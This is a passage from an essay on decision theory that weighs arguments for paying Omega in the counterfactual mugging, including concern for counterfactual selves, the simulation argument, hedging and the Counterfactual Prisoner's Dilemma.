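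Demski can accept much of this, because he never claimed that a contract obliges you to give Omega your hand. He asks which way of making decisions you would endorse, and a hypothetical commitment could be evidence of that, just as the poker players' imagined agreement is evidence of what is fair. But Dworkin's analysis requires the commitment to be evidence of some further reason. For the poker players that reason is fairness, and in the case of Demski's friend it is the friend's life. For someone who has seen tails and cares only about herself, the remaining candidate is the value the policy had before the toss, and Leong asked why she should give up a hand for that.

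## Is there a reason to pay that does not depend on commitment?

Some supporters of paying give reasons that don't depend on what you committed to, or would have committed to. They say that you care about the self who would have seen heads, that you may be a simulation, or that you can't be sure refusing is right. Leong doubted that any of these explains why you should pay. The argument that eventually satisfied him uses a version of the game in which Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands.

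### Do you care about the self who saw heads?

If you care about the person you would have been on heads, $100 may seem a small price for that person's $10,000. If a dollar in their hands matters to you *w* times as much as a dollar in your own, paying is worth *w* × $10,000 − $100, so you should pay if *w* is above 1%. In Leong's example of the hand, if losing it has an illustrative value of −30 and dying has one of −100, *w* would have to be above 30%.

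*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that this reason can apply even to someone who had no chance to commit. You might care about the world where the coin landed heads because you think it really exists, or for some other reason. But caring is not enough to make a follower of CDT pay, because paying on tails doesn't cause anything to happen on heads. A follower of EDT can pay, since her paying is evidence of what her other self receives. The reason also doesn't easily extend to a game that uses a digit of pi. Once you know that the digit is even, a world where it is odd is impossible, and according to the post, preferences about impossible worlds are nonsensical.

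Leong asked why anyone should care about a self who isn't real. Even if such selves are real, he thought, we can imagine an agent who doesn't care about them, just as we can imagine one who likes being hit on the head with a hammer. He saw no inconsistency in an agent who cares about other possible selves only when, for all it knows, it might be one of them. His opponent replied that there is a case for caring about counterfactual selves, but that Leong was asking for an impossible version of it, one that starts from an agent who doesn't care.

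That reply supports most of Leong's position. If no argument can persuade an agent who lacks this concern, the concern is a value that only some people hold, and it gives only them a reason to pay. A similar dispute arose in the comments on *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, where one commenter suggested that a follower of timeless decision theory would pay Omega if she cared about the counterfactual world. Another answered that you can always make one theory imitate another by changing what the agent wants, and that doing so "is not interesting".

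Some people say they don't care about counterfactual worlds. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), for example, the author said he doesn't, because the real world has its own problems. A commenter had suggested that most agents will eventually make themselves updateless and stop giving special weight to their own position. The commenter found it odd that the correct values might be ones almost nobody held. The author didn't see why the number of agents who share his values should affect what his values are.

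### Might you be Omega's simulation?

If Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, as Heighn supposed, you might be the simulation, and paying would then earn the real you $10,000. Let *s* be the probability that you are this simulation, and suppose that a simulated payment costs the real you nothing. Paying is then worth:

*s* × $10,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100

The expected value of paying is positive if *s* is above about 1%. If Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, you might set *s* at one half. Paying is then worth $4,950, the same as before the toss.

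Unlike concern for counterfactual selves, this argument can persuade a follower of CDT, because if she is the simulation, her payment causes Omega's prediction. She doesn't have to be sure how Omega works. If she assigns probability *k* to Omega using one simulation, then *s* is *k*/(1 + *k*), and she should pay if *k* is above 1%.

But like Heighn's argument, this one doesn't apply to Nesov's honest Omega, or to an Omega that predicts you without simulating you. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* adds that full simulations of complicated agents take a lot of computation, and that a simplified simulation might not make the same choice as the original.

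The number of simulations also matters. A commenter on LessWrong imagined an Omega that asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads, but runs two simulations of you. If you count the three possible versions of yourself equally, you are a simulation with probability 2/3, and paying seems to gain you about $33:

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ $33

Evaluated before the toss, the same policy loses 50 cents on average. The argument's defender accepted this and revised the calculation. Omega rewards the real you only if both simulations pay, so neither should be credited with the whole $100. If each is credited with $50, paying loses about 33 cents, so the revised calculation again favors refusing.

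This kind of double counting is part of a wider dispute about anthropic reasoning, or what you can infer from the fact that you exist and are observing something. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a case in which scientists toss a coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. Suppose she bets $15 on heads at even odds beforehand. Each time she wakes, she can take a further bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails.

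If Beauty counts the three possible wakings equally, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. As a follower of EDT, she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings on tails, so she counts the $5 twice:

1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × (2 × $5) = $0

A few extra cents make the bet attractive to Beauty, but if she takes every bet, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands. Critics conclude that a follower of EDT shouldn't adjust her probabilities for the number of wakings. The post disagrees, because her beliefs about the world would then depend on which decision theory she accepts, and even on how selfish she is. It argues that Beauty should, if she can, commit in advance not to take both bets. If she wakes without having committed, she has no reason to choose as though the experiment hadn't started, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

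The post compares Beauty with someone who meets Omega without having had a chance to commit. So a person can take the possibility of copies seriously and still refuse Omega once she is sure the coin landed tails. The simulation argument works by making her unsure how the coin landed, and she needs a view about how to count copies to decide how unsure she should be.

She also has to care about the person she may be a copy of, since a simulation may exist for only a few seconds and never see the $10,000. The commenter who defended the argument thought that self-interest should mean doing what is best for anyone with your identity, including the person you are a copy of. Another commenter thought that being the same person requires physical continuity, and wouldn't agree to be thrown into the sun in exchange for a perfect simulation. *Disentangling four motivations* describes a harder case,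 in which an agent wants paperclips and Omega simulates a version of it that wants staplers. Omega can still learn how the agent makes decisions, but the simulation has no wish to help the original. The post treats this as mainly a problem for followers of CDT.

A final example separates the simulation from the prediction. Omega predicts you without simulating you, but on heads your penniless friend Bill makes a copy of you and has it hear Omega's request just as you would on tails. You hear the request and can't tell whether you are the copy. One participant in the thread thought you should still refuse, because paying loses $100 if you are real and achieves nothing if you are Bill's copy. Another replied, repeating the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, that if you are the copy, Omega has certainly predicted whatever you now do, so if you pay you can be sure that the real you gets the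 prize. A follower of EDT can reason the same way, and would pay only if Bill were involved, although Bill has no effect on Omega or the money.

### Is a one-in-fifty chance of error enough?

Leong also considered paying because the case for refusing might be wrong. He thought that even a 1/50 chance of error would be enough. The threshold for hedging with $100 is just under 2%, so the figures bear him out, but only just. With a 2% chance that the argument for paying is right, you gain a dollar:

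0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $99 − $98 = $1

If Omega's reward were $9,000 instead of $10,000, the same doubt would no longer justify paying.

The margin also depends on how you compare the two theories. The before-the-toss calculation counts the $100 loss as only $50, because the coin had an even chance of landing heads. If you instead count the loss as $100 under both theories, the value of paying, if the argument for it is right, doubles to $9,900. At 2% confidence in that argument, the expected gain from paying then rises from $1 to $100. Neither theory determines which scale to use.

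A 1/50 chance that you have made a mistake also isn't quite a 1/50 chance that you should pay, because your analysis could be wrong in ways that don't favour paying. For instance, it might overlook a predictor who rewards people for refusing. To reach 1/50, you need a positive reason to believe in a theory that recommends paying. *Disentangling four motivations* describes one way to get there, which is to reject the alternatives. You might reject CDT because its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and then become suspicious of every updateful theory because of the trouble they have with anthropic reasoning. According to the post, most of the force of UDT comes from rejecting the alternatives in this way, but UDT also has its own difficulties, such as how to choose a prior.

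That seems enough to justify a 2% chance. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which rejects the usual case for being updateless, also expresses puzzlement at how confident people are about these subjects. But by the same reasoning, with $1,000,000 on heads, you should pay as long as you think the argument for paying has more than about a 0.02% chance of being right. If you always hedge like this, you will end up following whichever theory has the largest potential reward, however unlikely you think it is.

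Leong thought hedging was good advice for anyone who really met Omega, but no help in understanding decisions. Someone who hedges pays because there might be a reason to pay, which doesn't explain what the reason is. If she became certain that refusing was right, she would stop paying.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong came to regard the following game as a satisfactory justification for paying. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The LessWrong user cousin_it described the game in a comment as a symmetric counterfactual mugging, and Leong replied that he had thought of the same argument that morning. Leong confirms in a later post, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, that they thought of it independently.

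| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In Nesov's game, people who would pay do better on average but worse on tails, so the two sides disagree about whose results to count. That disagreement doesn't matter here, because someone who pays on both outcomes ends up $9,900 richer than someone who refuses on both, whichever way the coin lands. Cousin_it couldn't think of a game with the opposite result, in which ignoring counterfactual selves always earns more. No such game can exist if Omega responds only to policies, because a policy that does better on every outcome also has a higher expected value before the toss, so an updateless agent would choose it.

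But suppose that the coin has landed tails and that you can't now affect how you would have responded on heads. If you would have paid on heads, Omega will give you $10,000 anyway, so you keep all of it by refusing and end up with $9,900 by paying. If you would have refused on heads, you get nothing by refusing and lose $100 by paying. Refusing is better by $100 in both cases, and the same is true if the coin lands heads. The same reasoning leads both players to defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

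Choosing a whole policy doesn't avoid the problem if you choose it after hearing the result. On tails, the most profitable policy in the table is to pay only on heads. In a discussion of the game, one participant suggested this policy, arguing that Omega would recognise the intention to pay on heads and hand over the $10,000. Another replied that anyone who reasons this way on tails will also do so on heads, and so will refuse on both outcomes and get nothing.

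That answer assumes that your two responses match. If they do, the game has an easier solution, which a commenter suggested to Leong. If you are almost certain to respond the same way on heads and tails, then by paying you can expect to receive $10,000 yourself, in the actual world. You don't have to care about a counterfactual self or choose a policy for both outcomes. The commenter compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, one in a green room and the other in a blue room. Nobody would expect the colour to make one twin cooperate and the other defect, and the result of Omega's toss is just as irrelevant to how you decide.

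Leong at first wanted to treat the two responses as independent. He thought that an agent weighing its options should set aside what it knows about how it decides, because otherwise it might find that only one option was possible. After more thought, he agreed with the commenter. An agent could know that it would respond the same way on both outcomes without yet knowing what that response would be, and could then reasonably conclude that it would get the $10,000 by paying.

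Leong proposed to repair the argument by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and still $100 on heads. Someone who pays on both outcomes then gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, so paying on both still guarantees more than refusing on both. But because the two requests now differ, an agent that makes its decisions consistently might pay $100 and refuse $200. Leong suspected that the agent would therefore have to consider its whole strategy.

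The repair probably doesn't separate the two responses enough. Let *d* be the probability that you paid on heads if you pay on tails, minus the probability that you paid on heads if you refuse on tails. A follower of EDT will pay on tails whenever *d* × $10,000 is more than Omega asks for, so *d* must exceed 1% for a request of $100 and 2% for $200. Someone who pays $200 would almost certainly have paid $100, while someone who refuses $200 may well refuse $100 too, so *d* is likely to be far above 2%. To avoid this, Leong would need two requests so different that your answer to one is almost no evidence of your answer to the other.

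Even then, someone who considers each outcome separately would refuse whichever outcome occurred, and would be certain to miss out on about $9,900. That should trouble anyone who judges a way of deciding by how much money it earns. But followers of CDT already face this objection in Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes also end up poorer, and they think the predictor is rewarding irrational people.

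*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the loss more striking. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result and the rules, and asks for $1. If the prediction was that you would refuse, Omega does $1,000,000 in damage to you. Someone who would refuse whichever way the coin lands saves $1 but is certain to suffer the damage.

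One commenter said he would refuse, since Omega's threat depends on the choice of another self who doesn't exist. Another replied that the first had just announced he would refuse whichever way the coin landed, so Omega would predict this and punish him. This is a good reply, because the prediction and the damage are both real even though the other outcome isn't. But the sealed envelope also makes the game more like Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT will pay if *d* is above one in a million, while a follower of CDT will keep her dollar whatever the envelope says. A different commenter asked what people who already know that followers of CDT lose to Omega should learn from the new version. Others objected that Omega was now making a threat, and that giving in to threats encourages more of them. Leong told them to assume that nobody would find out and that Omega would never do it again.

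### Does the result carry over to Nesov's game?

Leong accepted that you could pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and still refuse in Nesov's game. But he thought the dilemma made the case for paying much stronger, by refuting the principle that you should hold fixed whatever you already know. He later acknowledged that this principle alone doesn't require you to refuse in the dilemma. When the coin lands tails, you take that as given, but you don't yet know what Omega predicted you would do on heads, so you don't know whether you will get the $10,000. You refuse only if you also treat your responses to heads and tails as independent, so someone can hold known facts fixed, reject that assumption, and pay.

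In Nesov's game, the same person gains nothing from the link between her responses. Omega gives no reward on tails, so paying leaves her $100 poorer however closely her choice matches its prediction. She always does whatever gives her the best expected result in the world she is in, so she pays in the symmetric game and refuses in Nesov's. Leong had thought it would be an "unprincipled fudge" to care about counterfactuals only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but her rule needs no special exception for them.

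Timeless decision theory seems to give the same two answers. A commenter under *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* described a similar game, in which you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of yourself who saw the coin land the other way. Another commenter first thought that a follower of timeless decision theory would defect, for the same reason she would refuse to pay Omega. He changed his mind when someone pointed out that her decision also determines what her other self does, and therefore what Omega predicted.

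The thread in which cousin_it proposed the symmetric game also contains an attempt to produce a certain gain from Nesov's original. Suppose you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. Someone who would pay Omega bets $5,050 on tails:

Heads: $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950

Tails: $5,050 − $100 = $4,950

Someone who would pay can bet on the coin before the toss so that she makes $4,950 however it lands, which is the average she could expect without the bet. No bet guarantees that much to someone who would refuse. The reply was that the bet requires knowing about the game in advance, and that with this knowledge you could simply have committed to paying.

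You can also turn the symmetric game into Nesov's by gradually reducing the reward on tails, *R*, while leaving the $10,000 reward on heads unchanged. On tails, someone who pays on both outcomes ends up with *R* − $100. She makes $9,900 when *R* is $10,000 and $50 when it is $150, breaks even at $100, and loses money below that. When *R* reaches zero, paying on heads no longer earns her anything, and the request on tails is exactly the one Nesov described. A supporter of UDT sees no important change in that request at $100, because being willing to pay on tails is still worth $10,000 on heads. For someone who refuses Omega, the change matters because $100 is where paying on tails stops benefiting the person who pays.
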